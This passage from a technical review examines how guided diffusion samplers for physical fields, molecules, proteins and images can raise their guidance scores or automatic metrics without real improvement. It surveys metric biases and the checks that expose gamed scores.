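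They blame the miss on the Jensen gap, which arises because DPS scores the average of the possible finished samples instead of scoring each one. However, they report only one guidance scale, chosen for stability, so weak guidance may explain part of the miss.

In their second experiment, they trained a model on the Stokes problem, which involves a viscous fluid, with and without a penalty on the residual of the predicted clean sample. The penalty clearly raised the ordinary diffusion loss, so the model fitted the data worse. This result does not isolate the effect of the Jensen gap, because a network of limited size may fit the data worse whenever training adds a second goal.

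Their benchmark gives more direct evidence about guided sampling. DiffusionPDE follows the gradient of the predicted clean sample's residual, while D-Flow optimises the starting noise using the finished sample's residual. The benchmark measures realism with an FID-like distance computed on features from a network trained on physical fields.

| Equation and measure (lower is better) | Unguided | DiffusionPDE | D-Flow |
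|---|---|---|---|
| Darcy (flow through porous rock): residual, × 10⁻⁴ | 1.59 | 1.07 | 0.53 |
| Darcy: distance from real fields | 0.78 | 1.44 | 1.00 |
| Poisson: residual, × 10⁻⁹ | 2.44 | 1.27 | 0.83 |
| Poisson: distance from real fields | 1.34 | 1.84 | 1.68 |
| Burgers: residual, × 10⁻³ | 1.33 | 1.03 | 0.73 |
| Burgers: distance from real fields | 0.12 | 1.13 | 0.70 |

Both methods lowered the residual on all three equations but made the fields less realistic. D-Flow scores finished samples, so scoring the average guess cannot be the only cause. The measures of quality also gave conflicting results. On the Burgers equation, DiffusionPDE moved the samples much farther from real fields but cut the error in the average field from 0.264 to 0.064.

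Lowering the residual does not always worsen the other measure. Zhang, Wang and Zou also trained a one-step generator to copy the unguided model's samples while lowering the residual of its finished outputs. On Darcy, this improved both measures, to 0.23 and 0.75.

### Why a residual favours some solutions

Bien, Darouich and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Mitigating Distributional Bias in Physics-Informed Generative Models*, explain how a residual penalty can pull a model away from its data. They study training, but the mechanism depends on the residual itself. Suppose x and y are both exact solutions, x is the training example, and the model's prediction always contains some random error δ. If the residual is less sensitive to errors near y, predictions centred on y can have a lower total loss than predictions centred on x. This happens when

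η ( E|R(x + δ)|² − E|R(y + δ)|² ) > |y − x|²

where η is the weight of the penalty. The solution y need not resemble anything in the data.

On the Burgers equation, the penalty cut the residual from 0.25 to 0.11 but increased a measure of the fields' distance from the data, from 0.12 to 0.57. Larger penalties shrank the variation within each field to less than a tenth of its normal size, so the fields approached the trivial zero solution. But on Darcy flow, a small penalty cut the residual from 6.0 to 0.28 and slightly improved the match to the data.

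They also generated transition states, the arrangements of atoms at the top of a reaction's energy barrier. The forces on all the atoms vanish there, so the penalty was the size of the forces predicted by a neural network. Adding this penalty lowered the share of valid transition states from 57% to 36%. Bien and colleagues suggest that this happened because the penalty is also low for stable molecules, where the forces vanish too. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the largest force in a typical structure doubled.

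### Exact solutions in the wrong proportions

A sampler can produce some solutions too often even if every sample satisfies the equation exactly. In *The Right Measure for Physics-Constrained Generation*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace one cause to the meaning of "given that the equation holds".

Suppose a base model spreads pairs (x, y) evenly over a rectangle, and the equation is y = f(x). The curve is flat from x = 0 to x = 1, then rises with a slope of 2.4 until x = 2. A random pair has zero probability of lying exactly on the curve, so one must allow a small error ε and let it shrink to zero. There are two natural ways to do this:

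- Allow an error in the equation, |y − f(x)| ≤ ε. The allowed band has the same height everywhere, so the flat and steep parts each get 50% of the samples.
- Allow a distance of ε from the curve. The band now has the same width at right angles to the curve, and the steep part is 2.6 times as long as the flat part. It gets 72% of the samples, and the flat part gets 28%.

Xu, Wu and colleagues argue for the first choice, because physical equations hold only up to small errors from rounding and modelling. To get from the second distribution to the first, one multiplies the density at each point by

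1 / √det(J Jᵀ)

where J is the matrix of the residual's derivatives. In the example, J = (−f′(x), 1), so the factor is 1 on the flat part and 1/2.6 on the steep part. This is the co-area correction. It makes no difference for linear equations, because the factor is then constant.

The correct proportions therefore depend on how one writes the equation. Dividing the residual by 2.6 on the steep part leaves the solutions unchanged, but the first method then gives that part 72%. To settle the proportions, a user has to decide which errors the equation allows.

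In their main test, they inferred the permeability of a material from three pressure readings. They found the correct distribution by drawing many samples without the constraint and keeping those that almost satisfied it.

| Method | Distance from correct distribution | Error in the spread | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler with the correction | 0.022 | 1% | 89% |
| Same sampler without it | 0.071 | 3% | 90% |
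| Projection to the nearest solution | 0.32 | 96% | 95% |
| Residual guidance | 0.22 | 56% | 93% |

Leaving out the correction tripled the distance but hardly affected the spread. Projection did far worse, so most of its error must come from how it moves the samples, not from the missing factor alone. Coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the reported intervals, stayed near 90% even when the spread was badly wrong, so checking it would not have revealed the problem.

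The guidance result comes from a random walk that follows gradients, not from a diffusion model, so it is only indirect evidence about guided diffusion. In a Burgers problem where the factor varied little, corrected, uncorrected and projected samples were almost equally accurate. Xu, Wu and colleagues also limit their criticism to using the samples to measure uncertainty, since someone who needs a single valid field may not care about the proportions.

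### Molecules guided by docking scores

A docking program places a candidate drug in a protein's pocket and estimates how strongly it binds, in kilocalories per mole. More negative values mean stronger binding. The estimate is rough. *Generative Molecular Design with Steerable and Granular Synthesizability Control* (2025) found a rank correlation of only 0.33 between docking scores and measured binding to the protein BRD4 across 60 molecules.

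Docking scores add up contacts between atoms, so larger molecules tend to score better. *A Genetic Algorithm for Navigating Synthesizable Molecular Spaces* (2025) therefore limits molecules to 50 non-hydrogen atoms and averages the docking score with a measure of drug-likeness to prevent reward hacking. This method's search can keep adding atoms. Guidance cannot do this in a diffusion model that fixes the number of atoms before generation, but choosing the best-scoring samples can still favour large molecules.

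*KinetiDiff* (Patel, 2026) guides such a model with the docking program AutoDock Vina. At each guided step, the method moves each atom slightly in each direction, recomputes the docking score after each move and uses the differences as a gradient. A molecule with 30 atoms needs 181 evaluations per step. Guidance stops for the last fifth of generation so that the base model can determine the fine chemical details.

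The best of 10,000 samples scored −11.05, compared with −9.27 for a known inhibitor of the target protein. But the same program both guided and scored the molecules, and the reported binding strengths are only rescaled docking scores. Patel also rebuilt and relaxed each molecule's 3D shape before the final docking, which would hide distortions in the generated shape. There were no laboratory tests.

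The choice of guidance score also affected how hard the molecules would be to make. On a scale where higher means harder, the median was 2.26 with docking guidance and 4.97 with a faster neural proxy. The proxy's network predicted binding well on test data, with a correlation of 0.72, but the simplified version that supplied gradients had a correlation of only 0.22 with the docking score. This is one small preprint, but it shows how a network that predicts binding well can still lead to poor guidance.

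Other work checks the geometry directly. *Benchmarking Generated Poses* (2023) introduced PoseCheck, which counts clashes, where atoms of the drug and protein overlap, and measures strain, the energy stored in a distorted molecule. The evidence from guided diffusion is mixed:

- *General Binding Affinity Guidance for Diffusion Models in Structure-Based Drug Design* (2024) found that guidance toward predicted binding reduced clashes in all three diffusion models tested.
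- *TAGMol* (2024) also had fewer clashes than two earlier diffusion models, but its molecules were highly strained. The paper attributes this to guidance placing atoms slightly wrong. Unguided diffusion models often produce strained molecules too, so guidance may not be the main cause.

The difference may arise because overlap with the protein weakens predicted binding, while a strained molecule can still appear to bind well. But strain values from different papers may not be comparable. According to *Blending experimental electron density information to protein-ligand interaction* (2026), older versions of PoseCheck compared the generated shape with a relaxed one, while a newer version compares the relaxed shape with the best alternative it finds. Because the newer version starts from the relaxed shape, it misses some of the distortion that the older versions counted.

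PoseBusters is a suite of pass-or-fail tests for such faults. It checks whether the atoms form one connected molecule, whether bond lengths and angles are normal, whether rings are flat where they should be, whether atoms overlap and whether the internal energy is reasonable. *Beyond Affinity* (2026), which mostly compares unguided generators and search methods, reports that most models do well on the tests of internal geometry but poorly on the test of internal energy.

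Passing these tests doesn't show that a molecule binds or that a chemist can make it. In the docking experiment by Liang and colleagues, at least 46% of the poses made with tightening sets passed the plausibility checks but were more than 2 ångströms from the true position.

### Proteins that satisfy a structure predictor

Structure predictors such as AlphaFold2 estimate a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence and give the estimate a confidence score between 0 and 1. In *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022) used this score as a design goal. They started from random sequences and searched for mutations that raised AlphaFold2's confidence score for a symmetric assembly of several copies.

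They tested 150 confident designs in bacteria, and almost none produced useful amounts of soluble protein. They then kept the designed shapes but generated new sequences with ProteinMPNN, a network that proposes sequences for a given shape. Of 96 new designs, 71 were produced at high levels, and the median yield rose from 9 to 247 milligrams per litre. Seven crystal structures closely matched the designs. The search had therefore found good shapes, but its sequences scored well with AlphaFold2 while rarely yielding useful amounts of soluble protein.

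Checking the designs with a second predictor could have revealed the likely failures in advance. RoseTTAFold2 did not confidently predict the structures of most of the original designs, but it did for almost all of the redesigned ones. Wicky and colleagues describe the failed sequences as adversarial, although their search used no gradients.

Other searches had similar results. In *Carving out a Glycoside Hydrolase Active Site*, bacteria produced no detectable protein from the original optimised sequence but did from six of eight later redesigns. New sequences may not help if the shape is impossible, which *Designing novel solenoid proteins with in silico evolution* suggests is why one family of designs failed in the laboratory despite high AlphaFold2 confidence. But optimising against a predictor can also work. *TorchCraft* (2026) optimised sequences directly through AlphaFold 3 and obtained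 binders (proteins that attach to a chosen target) that worked in experiments.

Evidence from guided protein diffusion is mostly computational. In *Controllable protein design with particle-based Feynman–Kac steering*, Hartman, Wallin and colleagues (2025) used a particle method to steer RFdiffusion, a diffusion model for protein shapes, toward a lower estimated energy between a binder and its target. They then checked the designs with a structure predictor that played no part in the steering. Steering increased the share that passed by 89.5%, so the improvement carried over to a different measure. Stronger steering made the designs less varied.

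By contrast, *Scaling Atomistic Protein Binder Design with Generative Pretraining and Test-Time Compute* (2026) searches during generation using rewards derived from the criteria that define success. Its higher success rates are therefore not measured with a held-out metric.

In *Off-Manifold Collapse in Guided Protein Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a clear failure in a related kind of generator. They steered ESM-2, a language model that fills in missing amino acids, toward solubility by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. As steering grew stronger, average predicted solubility rose from 0.12 to 0.38, while the confidence of the structure predictor ESMFold fell from 0.66 to 0.32. One result was a chain made entirely of glycine, the simplest amino acid, which had a predicted 99% chance of being soluble but an ESMFold confidence of only 0.35.

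They also steered ESM-2 with the gradients of property predictors, which is closer to guided diffusion. The predicted property rose, but ESMFold's confidence fell at every strength tested. ESMFold is built on ESM-2, so it is not a fully independent check, and low confidence does not prove that a protein would fail in the laboratory.

### Guided proteins in the laboratory

Xiong, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *ProteinGuide*, report a laboratory success for guidance during sampling. They wanted to improve an adenine base editor, an enzyme that changes single letters of DNA. They proceeded in four steps:

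1. They generated 2,000 variants with two unguided models.
2. They measured the variants' editing activity in bacteria.
3. They trained a classifier on the measurements to predict which variants were active.
4. They used the classifier to guide the same two models, generated 2,000 new variants and measured those too.

This single round of guidance achieved higher editing efficiency than seven earlier rounds of directed evolution, which repeatedly mutates a protein and selects the best versions. One of the two models was trained without any engineered editors of this kind, so it could not have reproduced known improvements from its training data.

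Gaming was probably less likely here because the classifier was trained on real measurements of the base models' own samples, which were similar to the sequences it later guided, and because the models changed only 86 positions in the protein. The failed AlphaFold2 designs began as random sequences and had no such limits. However, the two projects had different goals and used different predictors, so comparing them does not show that guidance is generally safer than search.

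*Unlocking Guidance for Discrete State-Space Diffusion and Flow Models* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, used a classifier to steer noisy protein sequences. The classifier was supposed to approximate a stability model but initially disagreed with it strongly. The researchers brought the two closer by generating guided samples, labelling them with the stability model and retraining the classifier on them. However, only laboratory measurements can show whether the stability model is right about the new sequences.

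## Automatic metrics that improve while images get worse

ESMFold was an imperfect check on the steered proteins because it shares a language model with the generator. Image metrics overlap in similar ways. A researcher may steer a sampler with one preference score and report a gain on another, even though both use the same image encoder and were trained on the preferences of people with the same tastes.

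### Errors that two metrics share

*ReNO* (2024) notes that HPSv2, PickScore and some versions of CLIPScore start from the same CLIP network, ViT-H/14. ImageReward uses a different encoder, BLIP, but its training prompts come from DiffusionDB, which also supplied prompts for HPSv2.

Suppose, as a simple model, that each of two metrics equals an image's true quality, plus an error that both share, plus an error of its own. These parts are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. If we select images whose first metric is 3 points above average, then true quality, the shared error and the first metric's own error are each 1 point higher on average. The second metric therefore rises by 2 points, twice the real improvement. A gradient can do worse than selection, because it can raise the shared error while quality falls.

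Some shared errors come from the people who rated the training images. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank faces described as AI-generated, half of which were real photographs. Among the real faces, participants tended to give higher ranks to those they found more attractive, even when the instructions mentioned only fidelity and quality.

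Mannering and colleagues then edited 100 face images along 40 attributes and scored the results with five preference models. Of these attributes, "attractive" had the strongest correlation with PickScore (0.64), MPS (0.49), HPSv2.1 (0.68) and HPSv3 (0.52). It ranked fourth for ImageReward (0.30), whose rater instructions stressed fidelity and prompt match. The editing tool may have changed image quality along with attractiveness, which would inflate these correlations. But the effect can be large. In one example, an attractive face from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with visible artefacts outscored an unattractive one from the far newer GPT-Image-2 on all four scores shown.

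The consequences go beyond image quality. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that optimising reward models disproportionately sexualises female subjects and reduces demographic diversity.

CLIPScore does not measure realism, so a garish image of an astronaut on a horse can score as well as a natural-looking one. The GenEval benchmark does not measure realism either. It uses an object detector to check whether an image contains the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions.

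Training a model to raise one metric does not always raise others. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* found that training on one reward mostly raised closely related metrics, and that PickScore did not rise consistently under any reward. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) reports more overlap between metrics in models that fill in missing parts of images. A version of FLUX.1 trained on HPSv2's choices ranked first or second in 9 of 12 evaluations by public reward models, but a version of BrushNet did so in only 4 of 12. GPT-4's judgements agreed with the FLUX.1 results, so real improvement may explain some of that overlap.

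### Preference scores and the guidance scale

*Guidance Matters* (2026) examines whether preference scores rise simply because guidance gets stronger. For the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse", SDXL images had these scores:

| CFG scale ω | HPSv2 |
|---|---|
| 5.5 | 31.45 |
| 10 | 32.23 |
| 15 | 32.57 |
| 20 | 32.60 |

HPSv2 kept rising even as the image began to degrade. HPSv2, ImageReward and CLIPScore showed the same trend when averaged over a set of prompts. Some of this rise may reflect a real improvement, because stronger guidance also makes images match their prompts better.

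To isolate the effect of colour, *Guidance Matters* changed only the saturation of 20 real photographs. HPSv2 rose significantly with saturation for 14 of them, and so did ImageReward. The content stayed the same, so a better prompt match cannot explain the result. The paper suggests that the metrics learned this from human raters, who tend to like vivid colours.

The bias is large enough to affect comparisons between methods. On 30,000 captions from the COCO image collection, raising the CFG scale from 5.5 to 10.8 increased the average HPSv2 score from 28.73 to 29.22. Z-Sampling, a newer guidance method, reached 29.56. Raising the scale of ordinary CFG achieved 59% of the newer method's gain.

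### The effective guidance scale

A new method may beat CFG at ω = 5.5 because it steers in a better direction or only because it pushes harder. *Guidance Matters* separates these explanations by measuring how far a method pushes in CFG's own direction. Let ε_u be the unconditional noise prediction, Δ the conditional prediction minus the unconditional one, and ε* the prediction that the method uses. The effective guidance scale at that step is

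ω_eff = (ε* − ε_u) · Δ / |Δ|²

For ordinary CFG, ε* − ε_u is ωΔ, so ω_eff equals ω. For any other method, subtracting ω_eff Δ from ε* − ε_u leaves a remainder perpendicular to Δ. Changing the CFG scale at the same step could not produce that remainder.

Take a two-dimensional example with ε_u = (1, 0) and a conditional prediction of (3, 1), so that Δ = (2, 1). CFG at ω = 4 gives (9, 4). Suppose a new method gives (12, 8). Then ε* − ε_u = (11, 8), and

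ω_eff = (11 × 2 + 8 × 1) / (2² + 1²) = 6

The new method differs from CFG at ω = 4 by (3, 4). Raising the scale from 4 to 6 accounts for (4, 2) of this difference, and the method itself contributes (−1, 2). A fairer comparison uses CFG at ω = 6, which gives (13, 6).

Some methods alter the sample directly instead of the noise prediction. For these, the researchers use two successive states to calculate the noise prediction that would have produced the same step. They then average ω_eff over all steps and run CFG at that average, so that the method and CFG are compared at the same effective guidance scale.

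Two methods with the same average effective scale can still differ in when guidance is strongest. A method with an effective scale of 2 in the first half of sampling and 14 in the second has the same average as CFG at a constant 8. This timing affects image quality, so a method could beat scale-matched CFG because of a better schedule rather than a better guidance direction.

### Eight methods at matched scales

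The comparison covers eight methods:

- Z-Sampling alternates strongly guided steps toward the image with weakly guided steps back toward noise.
- CFG++ reformulates text guidance as an inverse problem.
- SAG, PAG and SEG disturb the network's attention maps, which relate parts of the image to one another, and steer away from the resulting weaker prediction.
- FreeU amplifies some of the network's internal features.
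- Adaptive projected guidance (APG) removes most of the part of the CFG update that causes oversaturation.
- Transcendent Diffusion Guidance (TDG) is a method that the researchers designed to raise preference scores without improving the images.

TDG blanks out a random half of the prompt's tokens to obtain a third, weaker prediction, then pushes away from both that prediction and the unconditional one. *Guidance Matters* gives a plausible rationale, which is that CFG can only move along a line, while three predictions span a plane. But with the SDXL settings, a nominal scale of 5.5 multiplies the ordinary CFG direction by 7.15 and adds 2.75 times the difference between the full-prompt and weakened-prompt predictions. *Guidance Matters* chose these settings by searching for the highest HPSv2 win rate against CFG.

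The table gives results for SDXL on 100 prompts from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of user prompts and preferences. A win means the method's image scored higher than the CFG image for the same prompt. The last column is the average win rate across HPSv2, ImageReward, PickScore, CLIPScore and the aesthetic predictor.

| Method | Effective scale | HPSv2 wins against CFG at 5.5 | HPSv2 wins against matched CFG | Average wins against matched CFG |
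|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Sampling | 13.5 | 90% | 74% | 69% |
| CFG++ | 8.9 | 82% | 68% | 58% |
| SAG | 8.1 | 75% | 59% | 52% |
| TDG | 8.3 | 62% | 48% | 48% |
| SEG | 6.1 | 60% | 56% | 47% |
| PAG | 6.0 | 61% | 48% | 45% |
| FreeU | 7.5 | 52% | 42% | 40% |
| APG | 15.1 | 20% | 20% | 38% |

TDG appeared to be an improvement until it was compared with CFG of equal strength. Z-Sampling lost 16 percentage points but still won clearly, so stronger guidance explains only part of its advantage. Even that win should be interpreted cautiously, because CFG at 13.5 tends to oversaturate images, which makes it a poor baseline. Z-Sampling's win rate on the aesthetic predictor rose from 65% to 76% when the baseline changed from CFG at 5.5 to CFG at 13.5.

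With 100 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so many of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. A larger test on 3,200 prompts from HPSv2's dataset confirmed the main pattern, with HPSv2 win rates falling from 91% to 72% for Z-Sampling and from 67% to 47% for TDG. But SEG and PAG still won 66% and 65% of these comparisons at matched scale. On ImageReward they won only about half, so whether they improve on CFG depends on the metric.

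A more basic problem is that *Guidance Matters* relies on the same metrics it criticises. Matching the scale removes much of the bias toward strong guidance, since both images receive about the same amount of guidance. It does not remove a bias toward saturated colour when one method produces more muted images at the same scale. This may be why APG did so badly. At matched scale, HPSv2 scored ordinary CFG higher 80% of the time, even though APG's colours are closer to those of real photographs.

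The APG figures are also inconsistent. APG won only 20% of the HPSv2 comparisons with CFG at 5.5, yet its average HPSv2 was higher, at 28.70 against 28.51. This is possible only if its wins were much larger than its losses. The averages listed for HPSv2's own prompts are also identical to those for Pick-a-Pic, so the table may contain an error. The low win rate recurs on all three prompt sets and on Stable Diffusion 2.1, so HPSv2 probably does penalize APG, but the size of the penalty is uncertain.

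*Guidance Matters* makes conflicting statements about PickScore. A figure caption excludes it from the metrics that rise with guidance scale, while the discussion includes it among those that strong guidance affects most. The win rates suggest that its bias toward strong guidance is weak. Matching the guidance scale lowered PickScore win rates by an average of 1 point on Pick-a-Pic and 5 points on each of the other two prompt sets, compared with about 11 points for HPSv2 on all three.

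The aesthetic predictor often gave lower scores to strongly guided images. *Guidance Matters* calls it a fair judge because it evaluates only the image, but this means it does not measure whether the image follows the prompt. Mannering and colleagues cite research in which it systematically scored images of women higher than images of men. The results of direct noise optimisation showed that it is also easy to game.

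GenEval scores also rose with guidance. Ordinary CFG scored 55.8% at a scale of 5.5 and 59.6% at 14.1, and TDG scored highest of the eight methods, at 58.3%. Most of these differences are small. The counting scores are multiples of 1/80, which suggests one image for each of 80 prompts. If so, TDG's lead over matched CFG in counting, 53.75% to 47.5%, is a difference of five images.

### Flawed images and FID

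FID and Inception Score do not learn from human ratings, so they avoid the biases of preference data. They have other weaknesses, because they describe a whole set of images rather than each one. FID compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features of real (r) and generated (g) images:

FID = |μ_r − μ_g|² + Tr( Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2) )

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a single feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

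Flawed images can therefore improve FID by making up for lost variety. Suppose a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in real images, while guidance has reduced the standard deviation to 0.8. The FID is 0.04. If 4% of the generated images are then replaced with badly distorted ones, half with a feature value of −3 and half with +3, the standard deviation rises to 0.99 and FID falls to about 0.0002.

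Inception Score does not compare generated images with real ones. A generator that repeated one perfectly recognisable picture for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes would get the highest possible score, 1,000.

Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Images Speak Louder Than Scores*, looked for such failures in ImageNet generators that use CFG. They generated 50 images per class and rated each one with Q-Align, a quality model based on a vision-language model:

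| Images | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) | Q-Align (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 1.78 | 237 | 2.60 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 2.27 | 278 | 2.30 |
| VAR-d30 | 1.97 | 335 | 2.35 |
| REPA | 1.42 | 306 | 2.36 |
| LightningDiT | 1.35 | 295 | 2.26 |

LightningDiT had a better FID than real photographs but the lowest Q-Align rating in the table. All four generators also had higher Inception Scores than the photographs. Quality varied greatly between classes. Images from classes with an average Q-Align rating above 2.5 generally looked natural, while those from classes below 2.0 often contained blurred or distorted objects.

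Espresso makers were among the weak classes. When Shao and colleagues varied the CFG scale, the average rating peaked at 2.12 at ω = 1.3 and fell to 1.54 at ω = 5. Real photographs of espresso makers averaged 2.77. They observed that CFG removed many unrecognisable images but produced too many in a blurry style that is rare in the training data, and no scale they tried solved both problems.

Shao and colleagues' own method, FaME, steers the sampler away from the generation paths of images that Q-Align rated poorly. It raised DiT-XL/2's Q-Align rating from 2.30 to 2.52, while FID barely changed, from 2.27 to 2.18. FaME uses Q-Align to choose the failures, so that gain is not a held-out result. The score from a second quality model, HyperIQA, rose from 0.59 to 0.63, which matches its score for real photographs. These results support the claim that FID can miss a visible change in quality, although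 the paper reports no human ratings.

### When FID detects excessive guidance

FID does respond when guidance shifts the features of the whole set or makes the images too similar, as in Ho and Salimans's ImageNet results. *Guidance Matters* also reports a worse FID at high scales for DiT-XL/2, rising from 21.2 at ω = 4 to 25.6 at 8.0 and 24.0 at 9.2, while Inception Score stayed between 465 and 480. On COCO, the increase in scale that raised HPSv2 also worsened FID, from 13.6 to 14.2.

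The guidance scale with the best FID may not produce the images people like best. FID measures how similar images are to a reference collection, and users may want pictures that look better than ordinary photographs. *HyperHuman* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2023) reports that SDXL had a worse FID than the older Stable Diffusion 2.1 on pictures of people, 29.1 against 24.6. SDXL also scored worse when CLIP features replaced the Inception features.

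A user study in the same work suggests the opposite order. People preferred the HyperHuman model to Stable Diffusion 2.1 in 89% of comparisons, but to SDXL in only 60%. This evidence is indirect because participants didn't compare the two older models with each other. They also saw images at a higher resolution than those used in the FID test.

### Preference models since 2025

Newer preference models rank ordinary images more accurately. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) replaced CLIP with the vision-language model Qwen2-VL and trained it on a larger dataset that includes high-quality photographs. Across 11 image generators, HPSv3's ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.94, compared with 0.87 for HPSv2, 0.81 for PickScore and 0.30 for CLIP.

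However, HPSv3 depends partly on the older metrics. Its dataset extends HPSv2's and includes photographs that an aesthetic predictor scored in the top 10% of their category.

*Guidance Matters* repeated the Pick-a-Pic comparison with HPSv3. Matching the guidance scale lowered the eight methods' win rates by 6 points on average, compared with 11 for HPSv2. TDG's win rate still fell from 59% to 49%. APG won 39% of its comparisons with matched CFG, compared with 20% under HPSv2. HPSv3 therefore seems to reduce the bias toward strong guidance by almost half, though 100 prompts are too few for a precise estimate.

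UnifiedReward, another recent model, scored TDG 0.14 higher than ordinary CFG but 0.03 lower than matched CFG. It too rated stronger guidance higher.

A more demanding test is to optimise HPSv3 directly. Lim and Gandelsman (2026), in *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models*, trained a language model to choose settings such as the prompt wording and CFG scale for each image request. They rewarded it for high HPSv3 scores, then compared the results with the default settings. As a second judge, they used Gemini 3 Flash, which considered both prompt match and appearance. Ties count as half a win:

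| Image generator and setting | HPSv3 wins | Gemini wins |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, prompt wording | 65% | 38% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, CFG scale | 63% | 42% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, negative prompt | 74% | 57% |
| FLUX.1, prompt wording | 68% | 13% |
| FLUX.1, CFG scale | 65% | 47% |

Optimising the negative prompt, which describes what the image should avoid, improved both measures for Stable Diffusion 3.5, but optimising the prompt wording produced attractive images that ignored parts of the request. In one example, the prompt asked for a black-and-white picture of a White House hallway, but HPSv3 scored a colour image higher (10.95) than a correct black-and-white one (9.28).

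Disagreement with Gemini alone does not prove that HPSv3 is wrong. When Lim and Gandelsman used Gemini as the reward for FLUX.1's negative prompts, the win rate was 62% as judged by Gemini and 35% as judged by HPSv3. The black-and-white example is stronger evidence because anyone can check the image against the prompt. Lim and Gandelsman suggest first using a vision-language model to check that an image matches its prompt, then using HPSv3 only to judge appearance.

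*HPSv3++* (2026) takes a related approach, using separate training data for prompt-following and aesthetic quality. It also adjusts its ratings to the ability of the generator and the stage of training. Its accuracy on GenAI-Bench, a test of agreement with human preferences, is 76.3%, an improvement of 5.5 over HPSv3. That test uses ordinary pairs of images, so the result does not show how the score behaves when a sampler optimises it.

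### Known biases by metric

| Metric | What it measures | What it can miss | Known bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | Predicted human preference, given the prompt | Oversaturation and artefacts | Higher for strong guidance, vivid colours and attractive faces |
| ImageReward | Predicted human preference, given the prompt | Oversaturation and artefacts | Higher for strong guidance and vivid colours; weaker link to attractiveness |
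| PickScore | Predicted human preference, given the prompt | Artefacts under direct optimisation | Slightly higher for strong guidance; higher for attractive faces |
| HPSv3 | Predicted human preference, given the prompt | Small but important details of the prompt | Higher for strong guidance, but less so than HPSv2; higher for polished images and attractive faces |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | Predicted beauty | Whether the image matches the prompt | Often lower for strong guidance; higher for images of women |
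| CLIPScore | Match between image and prompt | Realism and natural colour | Higher for strong guidance |
| GenEval | Requested objects, numbers, colours and positions | Realism and variety | Generally higher for stronger guidance |
| FID | Similarity between generated and real sets of images | Flaws in single images; prompt match | Worse when guidance reduces variety; can improve when flawed images add variety |
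| Inception Score | Confident classification and coverage of classes | Realism; variety within a class | Higher for images that are easy to classify |
| Q-Align | Predicted quality of a single image | Variety across images | Lower for strong guidance in the one class tested |

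## Checks that expose a gamed score

A gamed sample and a good one can have the same guidance score, so telling them apart requires another comparison. Evaluators can compare the score with people's judgements, the sample with the base model's samples, the image with altered copies of itself, or the intermediate sampling steps with those of ordinary sampling.

| Check | What it compares | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
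|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength sweep | Guidance score and a held-out metric at several strengths | The point where more guidance starts to do harm | Flaws that the held-out metric ignores | A full set of samples at each strength |
| Blind comparison | Two or more images for the same prompt | Visible flaws and ignored prompts | Lost variety; errors that nobody can see | Hundreds of human judgements, or a cheaper model as judge |
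| Distance from base samples | A guided set and an unguided set | Drift of the whole set | Rare failures; whether a change is good | Hundreds of reference images |
| Variety within a prompt | Images with different starting noise | Collapse to one template | Distortions that add variety | Several images per prompt |
| Small augmentations | An image and slightly altered copies | Fine adversarial patterns | Broad changes, such as brightness | A few extra evaluations of the score |
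| Frequency analysis | Power at each level of detail | Unnatural fine texture | Wrong content | Almost none |
| Path checks | Intermediate states and ordinary noisy states | States unlike the training data | Bad images with an ordinary path | Stored states, sometimes a trained estimator |
| Prior consistency | A finished sample and the model's reconstruction of it | Implausible solutions that fit a measurement | Images that are too simple | Several network evaluations per sample |

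Evidence from guided sampling is limited, so much of what follows comes from image models trained on a reward. Training changes the network and can run for thousands of steps, so its failure rates may not apply to guided sampling.

### An audit at four strengths

Dandapanthula and Boffi say that reward hacking gets worse as the guidance scale increases, so a test at one scale reveals little. An auditor generates samples at several guidance scales from the same prompts and starting noise, then plots the guidance score beside a held-out metric. The numbers below are invented. Blind preference is the share of comparisons in which people choose the guided image over the base model's image, with ties counted as half.

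| Guidance strength | Guidance score | Blind preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 0.86 | 0.41 |

People's preference for the guided images peaks at strength 2. Raising the strength to 8 increases the guidance score by another 0.16, but people then prefer the unguided images.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measure such a fall by the normalised drop height. This is the final value of the true reward minus its peak, on a scale where the worst possible behaviour gets 0 and the best gets 1. Here it is 0.41 − 0.58 = −0.17. A drop is therefore negative, although the paper later counts drops as values above zero. Karwowski and colleagues found a drop in 19.3% of their experiments, which used small simulated worlds, such as grid mazes, where they knew the true reward.

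For images, nobody knows the true reward or its best and worst values. A preference rate also runs from 0 to 1, but it depends on which images people compare. The result also depends on where the sweep ends. Stopping at strength 4 would give only −0.03. A steady decline from the weakest setting would give a negative value too, so the whole curve is worth reporting.

With 400 independent comparisons at each strength, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points for each rate and 3.5 for the difference between two rates. The 17-point drop is clear, but the 3-point gap between strengths 2 and 4 is not, so either could be the best setting. The highest of several noisy rates also tends to be an overestimate, so it is worth repeating the comparison at the chosen strength with new prompts.

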